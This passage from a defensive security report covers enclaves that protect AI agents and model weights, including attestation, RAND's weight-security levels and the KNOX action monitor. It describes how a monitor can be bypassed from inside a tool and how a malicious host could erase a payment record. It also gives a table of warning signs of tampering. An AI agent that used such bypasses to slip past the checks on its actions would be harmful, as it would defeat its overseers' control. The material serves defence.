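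The primer lists the firmware, the kernel and the inference software among the things Cohere measures. It doesn't mention measuring the weights or publishing a build that outsiders could reproduce. Without these, a customer can confirm that the server runs software Cohere approved, but not what the software does or whether the weights are the right ones. The vault also handles only single requests, so the invoice company would still have to protect its supplier records itself.

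Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper sets out design principles, so outsiders can examine its reasoning but have no service to test. Its requirements go further than those in Cohere's primer. Everyone whose secrets enter the enclave should be able to read the source code and confirm that the running program matches it. The best way is a build process that gives identical output every time, so each party can build the program and compare the result with the published one. Otherwise, they can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on an independent project that has already done so.

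The tools that build the enclave also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that Intel's SGX build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware.

Apple allows more outside scrutiny, since outsiders can test the Private Cloud Compute builds in its public log. Outside audits can miss attacks, as Meta's auditors missed the relay attack, so a buyer should ask what an audit covered and whether anyone formally modelled the protocol.

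### Whether any framework covers the whole agent

Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end. They compared seven systems against nine kinds of protection. Omega, which puts many agents and a model in one virtual machine, came closest, directly providing five of the nine and partially providing the other four. None of the seven fully ensured freshness or resisted side channels, and only one directly protected shared agent memory. They also report that no deployed framework protects the databases where agents store their long-term records. MemTrust, described earlier, searches such records inside an enclave, but it is a prototype.

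Chains of agents are another gap. Suppose the company's office checks a coordinating agent, which checks a payment agent, which checks a tool server at the bank. Each report can be valid, but nobody has worked out in general when the office may trust the bank's server based on the checks made by the two agents. The reports also wouldn't show that the payment still matches what the office asked for.

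*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this on phones and other personal devices by putting the agent, the model and third-party applications in separate confidential virtual machines under Arm CCA. Each owner checks its own machine's report before sending in its secrets, and the machines exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. Running the agents this way took less than 5.15% longer than running them as ordinary processes.

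AgenTEE doesn't overturn the survey's verdict. It appeared in April 2026, before the survey, and all three of the survey's authors also worked on it. Nobody sold hardware with Arm CCA at the time, so the researchers used a prototype on a small development board, and they warn that it can't predict exactly how real hardware will perform. Their threat model covers parties who try to learn one another's secrets, but it excludes physical attacks and side channels and doesn't address a host that restores old records.

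KNOX appeared in October 2026, after the survey, and does more to control what the agent does. It checks the agent's actions against a list of expected ones, which a planning model writes before the agent reads any outside text. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, the monitor that enforces the list blocked all attempts to divert the agent to other tools but was less effective against programs that bypassed it from inside a tool. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding operating system restrictions raised this to 100%. The tools returned placeholder answers instead of doing real work.

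The strict matching would be awkward for paying invoices. The monitor compares a call's exact parameters with the plan, but the planner can't know an account number that appears only on an unread invoice. Taken literally, the rule would block payments to genuine accounts as well as forged ones, unless the company put the account number in its original request. This is less of a problem for the use Duddu and colleagues intended, testing an agent for regulators before release, because the share of blocked actions is itself a useful result there.

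KNOX's records also have gaps. The hardware's report doesn't directly show that the operating system's restrictions were in place. A crash discards the whole record of a run, so a malicious host could let a payment go out and then kill the virtual machine to erase the evidence. A complete record has a hardware signature over its final hash. The verifier treats a mismatched hash as tampering and a consistent record without a signature as an unfinished run. But anyone can compute consistent hashes, so an unsigned record doesn't prove what the agent did, and an auditor should compare it with the bank statement.

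KNOX also leaves physical attacks out of scope and doesn't address how to keep agent memory current between runs. The survey's conclusion therefore still holds, and a company has to combine separate protections itself. The company also has to decide what to show an auditor, because Forough and colleagues found that neither researchers nor regulators had defined a standard set of evidence.

### What RAND says enclaves add

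*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. It defines five security levels for preventing theft, from SL1 to SL5, and introduces enclaves at SL4 to protect weights in use. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves would be a major improvement if implemented correctly, but RAND judged them "not production-ready" in mid-2024. Companies now sell them for production, but the cheap physical attacks on DDR5 servers also appeared after RAND's assessment.

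At the highest level, SL5, a system should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Enclaves are not enough against this attacker. RAND wrote that nobody could currently reach SL5. The level requires eight independent layers of security, and weights that are not in production use must be stored on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommended developing devices that would hold weights much as existing security modules hold cryptographic keys. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

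An enclave closes only one route to the weights. A thief who finds a less protected copy elsewhere doesn't need to attack it.

A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarises RAND's requirements for enclaves at the two highest security levels. The enclave must resist physical attacks, its code must be audited and signed, and the key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside it. Server enclaves don't meet the physical requirement, and a key broker in an office wouldn't meet the key requirement. The RAND report has an author from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, so the white paper isn't independent support for RAND's conclusions.

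RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, not their alteration, so a company with an open model can't use them to judge its main risk. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme whose goals also include preventing malicious modification and sabotage. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote the proposal.

### Warning signs in operation

A deployment that passed every check at the start can still fail later. Most warning signs can also have harmless causes, so the company needs to decide in advance how to respond while the cause is still unknown.

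| Warning sign | Harmless cause | Dangerous cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors rise | A failing chip | Rowhammer | Hold payments, and stop other programs on the GPU |
| An attestation report fails | A software or firmware update | Altered software, or old firmware | Withhold the keys and find out which check failed |
| A report contains an old challenge | A network delay | Replay of a saved report | Reject it and send a new challenge |
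| The second machine gives a different payment | Different software versions | Altered weights, code or cache | Hold that payment and rerun it on both machines |
| The disk's version number is behind | A crash | An old disk put back | Keep the agent stopped and copy the disk |
| Someone requests a key unexpectedly | An unplanned restart | A leaked signing key | Refuse, and ask the provider what happened |

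When memory errors rise, the company should save the error log before anyone resets the GPU. It can then load the weights on a different card, check the hash again, and rerun recent payments there. Reloading on the same card clears the flipped bits but leaves the weak memory cells in place, and perhaps the attacker too.

A failed attestation stops the agent from restarting, so someone will be tempted to switch off the check to get the invoices paid. Paying urgent invoices by hand is safer. If the measurement caused the failure, the company should compare it with the builder's latest release. If no release accounts for the new measurement, the company has reason to treat the server as hostile and change every credential it has held.

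If the two machines still disagree after a rerun, the company can compare the weights' hashes and the software versions on both. The reference machine may be at fault, and a third machine can help identify the faulty one. If the machines agree on the rerun, the fault may have been brief, or an attacker may have restored the original data, so the company should also check the other payments from that period.

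A crash could explain a disk that is one version behind. If the software saves and counts every change, a larger gap is harder to explain that way and suggests that somebody restored an old copy. In either case, the company should rebuild the missing records from its own confirmations and bank statements before the agent pays anyone.

The company can spot unexpected key requests only if the broker logs them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline until the enclave needs it. The invoice agent needs the weights key only when it restarts, so a request at any other time is easy to notice. The broker has to stay online because the agent reports each new version number to it, so the company would have to put the weights key on a separate machine to keep that key offline.
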